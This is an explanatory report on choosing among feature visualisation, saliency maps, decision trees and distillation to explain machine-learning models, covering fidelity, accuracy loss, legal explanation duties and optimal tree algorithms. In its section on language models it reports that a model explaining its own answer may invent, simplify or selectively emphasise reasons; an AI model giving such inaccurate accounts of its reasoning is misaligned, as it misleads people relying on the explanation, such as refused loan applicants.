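# Choosing among feature visualisation, saliency maps, decision trees and model distillation

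## What the four methods explain

A machine-learning model is a program that has learned its rule for turning inputs into outputs from examples, rather than from a programmer. Some of these rules are short enough to read, but many are not. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple computing elements. According to the book chapter *Methods Overview*, a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, so nobody can follow the whole path from data to answer. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. A proprietary model may be quite simple and still be a black box. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release, is a black box because its makers keep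 its formula secret.

People may still want an explanation of a model that scores well on tests. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traces this demand to a mismatch between training, which optimises predictive performance, and goals that are hard to write into a formula. An employer using a hiring model, for example, also cares whether its decisions are ethical and legal. Four methods people use to meet this demand are feature visualisation, saliency maps, decision trees and distillation.

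### What goes in and what comes out

Feature visualisation shows what one unit in a trained neural network responds to. A unit is a single neuron or a channel, which is a group of neurons that apply the same detector at every position in an image. An optimisation procedure adjusts an image, often starting from random noise, until the unit activates strongly, and the resulting image is the explanation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) distinguishes this from attribution, the class of methods that score how much each feature of one input contributed to one output.

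A saliency map, the image form of feature attribution, shows which parts of a particular image most influenced one output of a trained network, such as the score for "dog". It is a heat map the same size as the image, with bright areas marking the most influential pixels.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, produced feature visualisations and saliency maps from one network, which they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Both methods use the derivative of a class score with respect to the pixels. To visualise a class, they followed the derivative step by step until they had an artificial image that scored highly and was not tied to any particular photograph. To make a saliency map, they computed the derivative once, at a given photograph, and took its size at each pixel, so the map applies only to that photograph.

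A decision tree is a model learned directly from a table of past cases with known outcomes, so it doesn't need an existing black box to start from. It reaches each output through a sequence of tests on the input features, and those tests are the rule the model follows. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a close relative of a tree, a list of seven if-then statements that other researchers learned from the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. The top line puts the risk of a stroke within a year at 58.9% for patients over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body. The risk is 8.7% for patients who meet none of the listed conditions.

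Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an already trained model, the teacher, on a set of inputs. The student usually learns from the teacher's probabilities for all the classes, which hold more information than its top answer alone. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a picture of a BMW. A classifier may give it a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot, and such ratios show how the teacher generalises. The paper's aim was a model that needs less computation to deploy. Its students were also neural networks, and their smaller size did not make them easier to interpret. Distillation helps explain a model only if the student is simple enough for a person to follow, in which case it provides a simpler rule that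 imitates the teacher.

Distillation and decision trees overlap, because a readable student model can be a decision tree. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik queried a neural network and grew a tree from its answers to describe the network. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, also used a network to train a tree, but they then used the tree in place of the network. A student that explains a teacher still in use is called a surrogate. When a readable model will replace the black box, *Am I Building a White Box Agent* treats accuracy as the key metric. A surrogate makes no decisions, so it should be judged first on how closely it agrees with the teacher.

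The four methods address different questions, and a good answer to one can be useless for another. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "Siberian husky". A feature visualisation of the husky output shows what an image contains when that output is very high, which may have little to do with this photograph. A saliency map marks the pixels on which this photograph's husky score depends, but not what the network does with them. Rudin shows a case in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. A decision tree trained on the same photographs as the network would show its own tests, which need not resemble anything in the network. A tree distilled from the network would match the network's labels more closely, but it would also reach them through its own tests.

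### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

A small decision tree serves as its own explanation because it is an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow how it turns an input into an output. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that such models are typically trained to minimise the average error plus a constant, C, times a penalty for being hard to interpret. For a tree, the penalty might be the number of leaves, so raising C gives a smaller tree, possibly with more errors.

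A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model produced by a separate procedure. Feature visualisations, saliency maps and surrogates are all post-hoc explanations. Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from the model. Post-hoc methods have the advantage of leaving the original model and its predictive accuracy unchanged, but their explanations may be wrong about the model.

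Rudin argues that some error is unavoidable, because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be a readable model with the same behaviour, and nobody would need the black box. The argument seems sound for explanations as she defines them, which are separate models meant to replicate most of what the black box does. Surrogates fit that definition. The argument applies less well to a saliency map made from derivatives, which does not try to replicate the network. Every number in such a map can be a correct derivative, and the reader can still learn too little from it, as with the husky and the flute.

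Decision trees are not always easy to read. Lipton observes that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and *Methods Overview* would call a model entirely interpretable only in the simplest cases, such as very short trees. Readability depends on what the tests measure as well as how many there are. Each test in Frosst and Hinton's tree is a weighted sum over the whole input, which for an image means every pixel. A reader can display the weights as a picture and often see what they pick out, but such a test is still harder to understand than "is the patient over 60?".

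### Local and global explanations

A local explanation covers one output, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs of interest. Murdoch and colleagues call these prediction-level and dataset-level interpretation. They contrast a doctor who must diagnose a single patient with an engineer who wants to know whether an image classifier discriminates by race. The doctor can start from a local explanation, but the engineer needs an explanation that holds across many people.

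Saliency maps are very local explanations. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. A surrogate for the whole model is a global explanation. A decision tree gives both, since the path one case takes is local and the full diagram is global, but the diagram can be enormously larger than the path. In a tree twenty levels deep with two branches at every test, each case passes through twenty tests, while the diagram has about a million end points. A person could check a single decision of such a tree and still have no idea how the tree behaves in general.

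Feature visualisation fits the division less neatly. Its pictures are global in the sense that they are not about any one input, so Murdoch and colleagues group them with the dataset-level methods. But each picture covers only one unit, and a network's behaviour depends on how a great many units combine.

The scope of an explanation can determine whether researchers notice a fault. Murdoch and colleagues describe a model trained on 14,199 pneumonia patients to estimate the risk of death. It had learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively and more of them survived. The researchers noticed this by inspecting the model's terms, each of which describes the effect of one or two features across all patients. Local explanations for patients without asthma might never have revealed it.

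### Fidelity, accuracy loss, computing cost and comprehension

This report compares the methods on four criteria. One is fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, and how to measure it depends on the method.

A decision tree is an exact explanation of its own decisions, provided that the tree shown is the one that makes them. A simplified diagram of a larger tree is not guaranteed to be exact. Even an exact explanation only describes how the model decides, and the model can still be wrong about the patients.

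A student's fidelity is its agreement with the teacher. Craven and Shavlik measure it as the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network give the same classification, and they distinguish it from accuracy, the percentage that the tree classifies correctly. When the task was to recognise promoters, stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, their tree agreed with the network on 85.7% of the test cases and was correct on 87.6%. Even high fidelity doesn't show that a student works the way its teacher does, because fidelity compares only their outputs. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her data, so a surrogate that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions and lead readers to believe, wrongly, that the model uses race.

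A saliency map ranks pixels by their influence on the model's output. It produces no outputs of its own to compare with the model's, so the equivalent check is to change the input. Altering high-scoring pixels should change the model's output more than altering low-scoring ones.

A feature visualisation is faithful if it lets someone predict which real inputs will activate the unit. *Feature Visualization* describes testing this on a unit whose first picture, with eyes and downward curves, suggested the tops of dogs' heads. The procedure then produced further pictures that were forced to differ from one another, and some had no eyes, which suggested the unit responded to fur texture instead. Dataset images broadly confirmed the new guess, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. This supports Frosst and Hinton's objection that a synthesised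 input is a single point and that other inputs could excite the neuron in the same way.

Fidelity scores for different methods are not on the same scale. For example, a student model's 95% agreement with its teacher cannot be ranked against a saliency map's score on a pixel-changing test.

Accuracy loss is the predictive accuracy given up when a simpler model replaces the best available one. In the promoter task the network was correct on 90.6% of the test cases, so replacing it with the tree would have lowered accuracy by three percentage points. Saliency maps, feature visualisations and surrogates cause no such loss because they leave the original model's predictions unchanged. Researchers disagree about how large the loss tends to be. Murdoch and colleagues expect simple models to lose accuracy on some complex datasets, whereas Rudin and colleagues find no scientific evidence of a general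 trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin and colleagues do grant that very small models almost always lose some accuracy, which matters for trees because they have to be fairly small for anyone to read them.

The methods require extra computation at different stages. Simonyan and colleagues needed one backward pass through the network for each basic saliency map, while feature visualisation takes a whole optimisation run per unit. A decision tree or distilled student model needs most of its extra computation during training, and Frosst and Hinton note that a tree will often make predictions much faster than the network. The Gradient's *Interpretability in Machine Learning* reports that every approach its author had seen adds training or processing time, reduces accuracy, or both.

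Reader comprehension is how well the intended readers can use an explanation, for instance to predict what the model will do with a new input, which researchers call forward simulation. It depends on the reader. Murdoch and colleagues remark that a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want something different from the same model. Researchers often use a proxy for comprehension. Craven and Shavlik, who admit that comprehensibility is hard to measure, counted the tests in each tree and the symbols in those tests. Such counts are easy to make and probably a rough guide to comprehension, but they don't involve any readers.

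| | Feature visualisation | Saliency map | Decision tree | Distilled readable student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes in | A trained network and one unit | A trained network, one input and one output | Cases with known outcomes | A teacher and a stock of inputs |
| Comes out | A synthesised input | A heat map over the input | A model made of tests | A simpler model, sometimes a tree |
| Question | What does this unit respond to? | Which parts of this input mattered? | What rule does the model follow? | What simpler rule imitates the model? |
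| Kind | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Interpretable model, if small | Post-hoc as a surrogate; interpretable model as a replacement |
| Scope | All inputs, one unit | Local | Local (one path) and global (whole tree) | Global; also local if the student is a tree |
| Fidelity | Does the picture predict which inputs activate the unit? | Does changing high-scoring parts move the output most? | Exact for the tree in use | How often does the student agree with the teacher? |
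| Accuracy loss | None | None | Possible | None as a surrogate; possible as a replacement |
| Computing cost | One optimisation run per picture | At least one backward pass per map | Training the tree | Running the teacher on the inputs and training the student |
| Comprehension | Can readers name what the picture has in common with real inputs? | Can readers tell what the marked areas imply for the output? | Can readers follow the tests to the output? | Can readers use the student to predict the teacher? |

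## Setting out the question, the reader and the limits

A practitioner can usually discard some of the four methods before computing anything by answering six questions: who will read the explanation, what they will do with it, whether it concerns one decision or the whole model, what kind of input the model takes, whether the model's weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) are accessible, and whether another model may replace it. The answers often leave only one or two methods worth trying.

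### The reader and the purpose

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts readers into four groups by what they know and what they want. Developers know a lot about machine learning but often little about the field in which the model works, and they want to find and fix the model's faults. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, know a lot about the field but often little about machine learning, and they use the model's outputs in their own decisions. Auditors and compliance officers know something of both and check the model for fairness, robustness and compliance with rules. The people a decision affects, such as patients and customers, may know little of either and want to understand or contest the decision. One person can hold several of these roles, as when a developer audits a model.

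A developer knows enough to read any of the four outputs. Operators and affected people have little use for a feature visualisation, because it concerns an unfamiliar unit inside the model rather than the case in front of them. An affected person will probably also struggle with a full tree diagram or a list of attribution scores, although a sentence based on either might be enough. Auditors need to know how the model treats whole groups of people, so feature visualisations and single saliency maps can only supplement broader evidence.

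*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) reports interviews with twenty finance professionals, most of them in Europe, about what they need from explanations. One had shown a business team plots from SHAP, a feature-attribution method that divides a prediction among the input features by measuring how the output changes as features are added in different orders. The team was used to regression coefficients and did not understand the plots, so the interviewee sorted the effects by hand into linear, inverse and complex ones. A consultant who certifies AI systems described giving end users a short reason, such as a low balance, and keeping the technical detail for developers and auditors who trace the decision back. These are individual accounts, but they suggest that when readers lack technical knowledge, the method can often still be used if somebody has time to translate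 its raw output for them.

The purpose rules out more techniques. In *Interpretability techniques*, Ward distinguishes understanding a past failure from predicting and preventing future ones, and advises writing down a requirement before picking a technique. One of Ward's examples is that investigators must be able to explain individual decisions after an accident to find its cause. A decision tree newly trained on the same data would not help them, because it is not the model that failed. Someone who wants to anticipate future failures can rule out using a single saliency map alone, because it covers only an input the model has already seen.

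An affected person who wants a different outcome next time needs to know what to change. *Explainability methods overview*, a Carpentries Incubator lesson for people learning to explain models, criticises saliency maps and similar methods for not showing why the marked part of the input mattered. The path through a decision tree is more useful to this person if the tree itself makes the decision, because each test on the path has a threshold, such as a minimum income. Counterfactual explanations, which are not among the four methods, also help by giving a change to the input that would have altered the output.

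### One decision or the whole model

If the question concerns one decision, feature visualisation is unsuitable. A global surrogate is risky, because a student that agrees with its teacher on 95% of cases may disagree on this one. Running both models on the case would reveal a disagreement, but even if they agree, the surrogate's path is only a hypothesis about how the teacher reached its output.

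A single saliency map can't answer a question about the whole model, but a large collection of attributions may. The Carpentries Incubator lesson describes computing SHAP values for every case and averaging their absolute sizes to rank the features. This works for a table, because a column such as income means the same thing in every row, but it makes much less sense for photographs, where the same pixel may show grass in one and a face in the next. The ranking also omits the direction of each effect, so an auditor could learn that age matters a lot without learning which age groups it harms.

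Some readers need both global and local explanations. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) advises engineers to start with a global analysis, to identify the dominant variables and check whether the model behaves in a physically plausible way, and then to apply local attribution to failures and anomalies. In their field, a surrogate is a fast emulator of a simulation and can itself be a black box, so an engineer who asks for a "surrogate" may not be asking for a readable student model.

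### The input, the weights and the freedom to replace the model

Decision trees suit tables because each column already has a meaning that a test can use. Feature visualisation works poorly on tables because, although an optimiser can produce a row of numbers that strongly activates a unit, readers cannot take in that row at a glance as they might a picture. The row may also be unrealistic. In a medical table, for example, it may describe a patient who could not exist.

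For images, an ordinary decision tree isn't a useful option unless someone first turns the images into readable measurements, such as the width of a tumour, because a test on the brightness of one pixel means little to a reader. Saliency maps and feature visualisations remain options, since their output is itself an image.

With text, a saliency map can highlight words instead of pixels, and a decision tree can test whether a word occurs. Feature visualisation in its usual form does not apply, because it adjusts its input in small steps and words have no intermediate values.

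Access to the weights matters mainly for methods that use derivatives. Someone who can only send inputs to a model and receive its outputs cannot use feature visualisation or derivative-based saliency maps. They can still attribute outputs to parts of the input by altering those parts and querying the model again. They can also distil the model, since the student needs only the teacher's outputs, though a provider that returns only the top answer withholds the more useful class probabilities. Dhar and colleagues warn that methods without internal access may be less faithful, particularly for highly non-linear models. If the provider allows no queries at all, a record of past inputs and outputs can still be used to train a surrogate, but nobody can check it against the model on new cases.

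The last question is whether the model may be replaced. If it has to stay, a decision tree trained directly on the data is ruled out, because it would explain its own decisions rather than the model's. If the model may be replaced, a small tree is worth trying first, since it would need no separate explanation. Testing would then show whether it is accurate enough.

In regulated fields the practitioner may not be free to make this choice. Two people whom Evite and colleagues interviewed said that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow black boxes such as neural networks in decision-making. They were describing supervisory practice, not quoting a rule. Another interviewee described the opposite pressure from a project in Asia, where a bank had used a black-box model with unconventional data, such as app logins, to pre-approve customers, and its credit-card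 base had grown by 40%. A bank with that experience would want strong evidence before replacing the model with a decision tree.

### What the law requires an explanation to contain

When a decision affects a person, the law may specify part of what the explanation must contain. Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company that only supplies a score can also owe this information. The law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated a credit score as an automated decision where a third party relies heavily on it to grant or refuse a contract.

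The main ruling on what the explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, but the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value.

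The CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data went into the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. For credit profiling, the judges suggested that a national court could accept an account of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. They also held that a company must explain its processing even when it is complex.

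A trade secret does not automatically override the right. A company that claims one must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases. A vendor's secrecy may therefore prevent a practitioner from using a method that needs the weights, but it does not remove the duty to explain.

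A short decision tree that makes the decision itself meets the GDPR duty most directly. Its path shows which data and thresholds counted, and changing one answer shows whether the result would have differed. Someone still has to put the path into plain words, and a printout of a large tree would probably fail for the same reason as a formula. Attribution scores indicate which data mattered but not how much they would have to change, so the company would need to rerun the model with altered data. Surrogates may not satisfy the words "actually applied", because their tests may differ from the model's. A company could use a surrogate to find likely reasons, but it would have to check them against the model before sending them out.

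The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that they were still under negotiation in summer 2026.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a further right to an explanation, for decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, not on the provider that built it. The deployer must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A decision tree's path or a checked attribution could help explain the main elements. None of the four methods can show the system's role, such as whether an employee reviewed the output, because that is a fact about the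 organisation.

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the amending law kept the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general date appears to govern it. However, the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk and the provider's duty to supply instructions for use, on which the deployer's explanation depends, are in the postponed part and apply from 2 December 2027. An applicant could argue that the right exists already, and a deployer could answer that no system formally falls under it until December 2027. A lender would gain little by waiting, because the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the GDPR duties unaffected.

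In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants refused credit to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot just cite an internal policy or a failure to reach a qualifying score, and the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered. Feature attribution comes closer to meeting this duty than to meeting the European ones, because the lender must give the main reasons but need not explain what would have changed the result. The attribution scores still have to be faithful to the model, and each feature needs a name that an applicant would recognise.

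| Duty | Feature visualisation | Saliency map or other attribution | Decision tree in use | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | No | In part; needs a test of how changed data would alter the result | Yes, if short and put into plain words | Only as a source of reasons to check against the model |
| AI Act Article 86 | No | Main elements only | Main elements only | Main elements only, after the same check |
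| Regulation B | No | Yes, if faithful and the features have plain names | Yes | Only after the same check |

A student that replaces its teacher belongs under "decision tree in use" if it is a readable tree.

### What published guides recommend

Published guides agree that the choice should start from the need, not the technique. Ward sets out five steps: define the requirement, decide what type of interpretability would meet it, implement a technique, present the result to suit the audience, and evaluate its suitability and its faithfulness to the system. Ward notes that the third step may lead to choosing a transparent model, and that some techniques produce explanations too technical for doctors or lay users.

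The Carpentries Incubator lesson places each class of methods on three axes: whether it is local or global, whether it needs internal access to the model or only queries, and whether it is built-in or post-hoc. According to the lesson, there is no simple answer to which explanation to use when, and its practice scenarios have no official solutions. The axes are useful, but the lesson lists random forests among its transparent models. This is hard to defend, because a random forest combines the predictions of many trees and nobody can follow them all at once.

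Dhar and colleagues go further and pair methods with readers. They match derivative-based attribution and surrogates with developers and auditors, and counterfactual explanations with operators, auditors and affected people. Their table of methods omits feature visualisation and trees that replace the model, because the guide concentrates on post-hoc explanations of text systems. They call the pairings indicative starting points and ask readers not to take the table literally. A literal reading would offer an affected person none of the four methods.

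Their worked example shows why. In it, a hospital model estimates a chronic heart failure patient's risk of being readmitted within 30 days. The reader is a clinician who needs an explanation for one patient, and the hospital has full access to the model but little computing power. They choose SHAP and present the scores as a ranked bar chart, although their table groups SHAP with the surrogates, which it pairs with developers and auditors. The practical limits and the format affected the choice more than the table's pairing of methods with readers.

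The choice of reader can also hide a problem in this example. Dhar and colleagues point out that an explanation for the clinician may leave the patient with none. The bar chart might show that earlier hospital stays raised the predicted risk, but not that such stays are related to a patient's income. An auditor looking for that pattern needs data on groups of patients, which no explanation of a single prediction contains. Since the hospital is imaginary, the example illustrates how to reason about the choice and is not evidence that clinicians understand bar charts.

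### What carries over to language models

The same questions apply to large language models, but the answers rule out more methods. Many of these models are available only as a service. The Carpentries Incubator lesson gives the example of GPT-4, whose weights users cannot obtain. Customers of such a service can use only methods that work by querying the model, and Dhar and colleagues note that these often need hundreds of queries to produce an explanation.

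Attribution carries over best when the model gives one short answer. The Carpentries lesson describes a company that adapts Llama 2, a model with open weights, to judge restaurant reviews and wants to know which words show that a customer liked the food. Highlighting words suits that question but is less suited to a page of generated text, because each word is a separate output with its own influences and the practitioner has to decide which words to explain.

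Developers who want to see inside a language model need something other than standard feature visualisation, and Dhar and colleagues list two candidates. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that re-express a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Circuit tracing is a search for the internal components that together produce a behaviour. Both require the model's weights and often a lot of computing power, and Dhar and colleagues recommend them only for developers.

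A decision tree cannot write a reply, so it cannot replace a general language model. It might replace or imitate one on a narrow task with a few possible answers, such as sorting reviews into good and bad. Distilling a language model into a smaller one can save computation, but the smaller model is not readable.

Users can also ask a language model for its reasons, which they can't do with an image classifier or a credit model. Dhar and colleagues consider the answers easy for non-experts to understand but prone to invention, simplification and selective emphasis. They think polished wording is dangerous when it justifies refusing a loan, because it can hide the lack of a sound reason.

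Whether readers can check a written explanation depends on what it is based on. Evite and colleagues interviewed one professional who used a language model to put SHAP scores into plain words. A colleague can check that text against the scores, and another interviewee insisted on constant manual checks. When a model explains its own answer, there may be no separate record to check against, and the explanation can sound plausible but have little to do with how the model reached the answer.

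Users of these systems sometimes have a question that none of the four methods is designed to answer. One interviewee, who worked with a tool that answers questions from company documents, wanted to know whether an answer came from the source. The interviewee used automated checks that compare the two, which requires no access to the model's workings.

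## Testing whether a decision tree can do the job

If another model may replace the black box and the data are tabular, the practitioner can train a small decision tree and measure how much less accurate it is than the black box. The result depends partly on the algorithm that grows the tree, so one inaccurate tree doesn't rule out a more accurate one of the same size.

### Growing a tree one test at a time

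Most software grows trees greedily, picking the best test for the current cases and never revisiting the choice. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, which starts with all the training cases. If they all belong to one class, or the tree has reached its size limit, the algorithm makes a leaf, an end point that predicts the majority class. Otherwise it tries every feature and threshold, keeps the test with the best score, splits the cases in two and repeats the procedure on each part.

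A common score is Gini impurity, which measures how mixed a group is. If a share p of the group belongs to one of two classes, the impurity is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². It is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mixture. These eight invented loan applicants show how it works:

| Income (thousand euros) | Missed a payment before | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Yes | Yes |
| 21 | No | No |
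| 24 | Yes | Yes |
| 27 | No | No |
| 30 | No | Yes |
| 34 | Yes | Yes |
| 42 | Yes | No |
| 55 | No | No |

Half of the eight applicants defaulted, so the impurity starts at 0.5. Asking about missed payments gives two groups of four, one with three defaulters and one with a single defaulter. Each group has an impurity of 1 − 0.75² − 0.25² = 0.375, so the average is also 0.375. Asking whether income is at most 38 gives a group of six with four defaulters and a group of two with none. Their impurities are 0.444 and 0, and the average weighted by group size is 6/8 × 0.444 = 0.333. No other income threshold scores lower, so the income test goes at the top of the tree. Among the six poorer applicants, the best next test is the one on missed payments. The finished tree has three leaves and predicts default for applicants who earn at most 38 and have missed a payment. It classifies seven of the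 eight applicants correctly.

Either first test, used alone, would misclassify two applicants, so the two tests have the same error rate. Gini impurity distinguishes them because it is lower when a test isolates a pure group. It is a proxy for accuracy, and it helps when an algorithm chooses each test without considering later ones.

Greedy algorithms can fail badly because they look only one step ahead. Suppose a machine breaks down exactly when one of two valves is open and the other is closed, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither valve's position alone helps predict a breakdown, so a greedy algorithm has no basis for testing either, although testing both would predict every breakdown. Greedy algorithms are fast, since most of the work is sorting each column, but van der Linden and colleagues point out that in theory greedy trees can be arbitrarily larger than necessary.

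### Searching for the best small tree

An optimal algorithm scores whole trees instead of single tests. Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees (GOSDT), a leading example, minimises the error rate on the training cases plus a penalty λ, set by the user, for each leaf. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the training cases, which is more than 100 cases out of 10,000.

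The penalty does little to prevent overfitting when data are scarce. In the loan table, a fourth leaf could correct the last error by predicting default for applicants without missed payments who earn between 28.5 and 38. The objective would fall from 0.125 + 0.03 = 0.155 to 0.04, but the new rule would rest on one person. A safer way to choose λ is to try several values and compare the trees on cases kept out of training. In experiments on 109 real datasets, van der Linden and colleagues found such tuning essential for optimal trees, although the tuning method rarely mattered. After tuning tree size, they also found optimal trees less prone to fitting noise than greedy ones, contrary to earlier critics' claim that an exhaustive search is bound to do so.

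With 60 yes-or-no features and five levels of tests, the search involves about 25 billion subproblems in the worst case. Branch and bound reduces the work by ruling out large parts of the search that cannot contain the best tree. For each group of cases, the algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the penalised error of the best subtree. Turning the group into a leaf gives a penalised error of λ plus the leaf's errors as a share of the whole dataset, which is an upper bound. Splitting the group creates at least two leaves, so it gives at least 2λ. Suppose λ is 0.01, the dataset has 10,000 cases and a leaf would make 80 errors. The leaf's penalised error is 0.018 and any split's is at least 0.02, so the algorithm stops searching for ways to split that group.

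The algorithm also uses bounds to choose between tests. Suppose it has found a tree that starts with income and scores 0.14, where lower is better. If it can prove that every tree starting with age scores at least 0.15, it rules out age as the first test without building those trees. It also stores its answers for reuse. Applicants who earn at most 38 and have missed a payment form the same group whichever test came first, so the algorithm needs to find the best subtree for that group only once.

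Algorithms that search for an optimal tree struggle with hundreds of features or deep trees. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of algorithms that restricts the full search to the top of the tree. SPLIT considers every combination of tests down to a chosen depth, assuming that all later tests will be chosen greedily. It then fixes the top and replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal subtrees. A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, looks ahead by one test, fixes that test, and repeats the process in each branch.

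Babbar and colleagues looked at collections of near-optimal trees for six datasets and found that the tests generally matched the greedy choice more often towards the leaves. This was the reason for being careful at the top of the tree and greedy at the bottom. On hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10 and LicketySPLIT usually about one. When the penalty was so high that the best tree was tiny, SPLIT could be slower than GOSDT, but every method took about a second.

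Neither SPLIT nor LicketySPLIT can prove that its tree is the best one, but the measured loss was small. For some penalties, even LicketySPLIT's trees had an objective within about 0.001 of the optimum, or one extra training error per thousand cases. The algorithms' developers obtained these results on ten datasets, after reducing the columns to a limited set of yes-or-no questions. On 2,000-row samples of four datasets, that reduction made almost no difference to the objective.

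Whether an optimal or near-optimal tree is worth the trouble depends on the size limit. Van der Linden and colleagues traced much of the earlier disagreement on this question to that limit. Previous studies had usually found optimal trees one or two percentage points more accurate than greedy trees of the same depth. Without a depth limit, greedy trees could match or exceed the accuracy of optimal trees, but only by growing much larger, and adding data did not close the gap in size. A practitioner whose readers need to see the whole tree therefore has a good reason to try SPLIT or GOSDT before concluding that trees are too inaccurate.

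### Measuring the accuracy loss

The tree and the black box must be trained on the same cases and tested on the same cases. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) provide a template in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They trained each model on half of the data, tuned its settings on a quarter and tested it on the remaining quarter, then rotated the parts so that every case was used for testing once. The test cases must not be used to choose λ, the depth or the features.

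The black box needs as much tuning as the tree, because comparison with a weak model understates the performance lost by using the tree. XGBoost, which adds up many small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, is a sensible minimum. Newer candidates include tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on other tables. They take the user's training table as part of their input and predict new rows without further training. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) reports that one of them, TabPFN-2.5, accepts up to 50,000 rows and matches combinations of models that took four hours to tune.

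The difference in error rates needs a confidence interval. Suppose that on 2,000 test cases both models are wrong on 190, only the tree is wrong on 110 and only the black box is wrong on 70. Their error rates are 15% and 13%. The shared errors cancel, so the difference is (110 − 70)/2,000, or 2 percentage points. If a is the number of cases that only the tree gets wrong, b the number that only the black box gets wrong and n the number of test cases, the standard error of the difference is

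√(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n

The standard error here is 0.67 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from 0.7 to 3.3 points. If the two models had been tested on separate test sets of the same size, the interval would have been wider, from about −0.2 to 4.2 points, and would have included zero.

Errors per thousand cases are easier to weigh than percentage points. In this example, the tree makes 20 more errors per thousand, and the data are compatible with anything from 7 to 33. A lender should count approvals of people who default separately from refusals of people who would have paid, because the two errors have different costs. It should also decide beforehand how many extra errors it would accept, or it may be tempted to set the limit just above the result.

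A small test set can hide a real loss of accuracy. With 200 test cases and the same proportions, the interval runs from 21 fewer errors per thousand to 61 more. Although this interval includes zero, it does not show that the tree is as accurate as the black box.

The interval is also computed for two fixed models, but a different sample of training cases could have produced a better or worse tree. The practitioner should therefore repeat the comparison on several random splits of the data and report the spread. Because these repetitions share many training cases, a standard formula for independent experiments would make the result look too certain.

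### What benchmarks can and cannot predict

Choosing an interpretable model would take less work if the type of dataset indicated which one to use. Billa and colleagues tested whether it does by comparing nine methods on 137 real tables with a numerical outcome and seven methods on 79 real tables with two classes.

Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of methods for classification. Explainable boosting machines, which add up separate effects of one or two features, had a slight lead, and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did poorly. The other methods' results overlapped. They then tried to predict which of two methods would do better on a dataset from properties such as its size and class balance, and mostly failed. For classification, they recommend training several models and comparing them.

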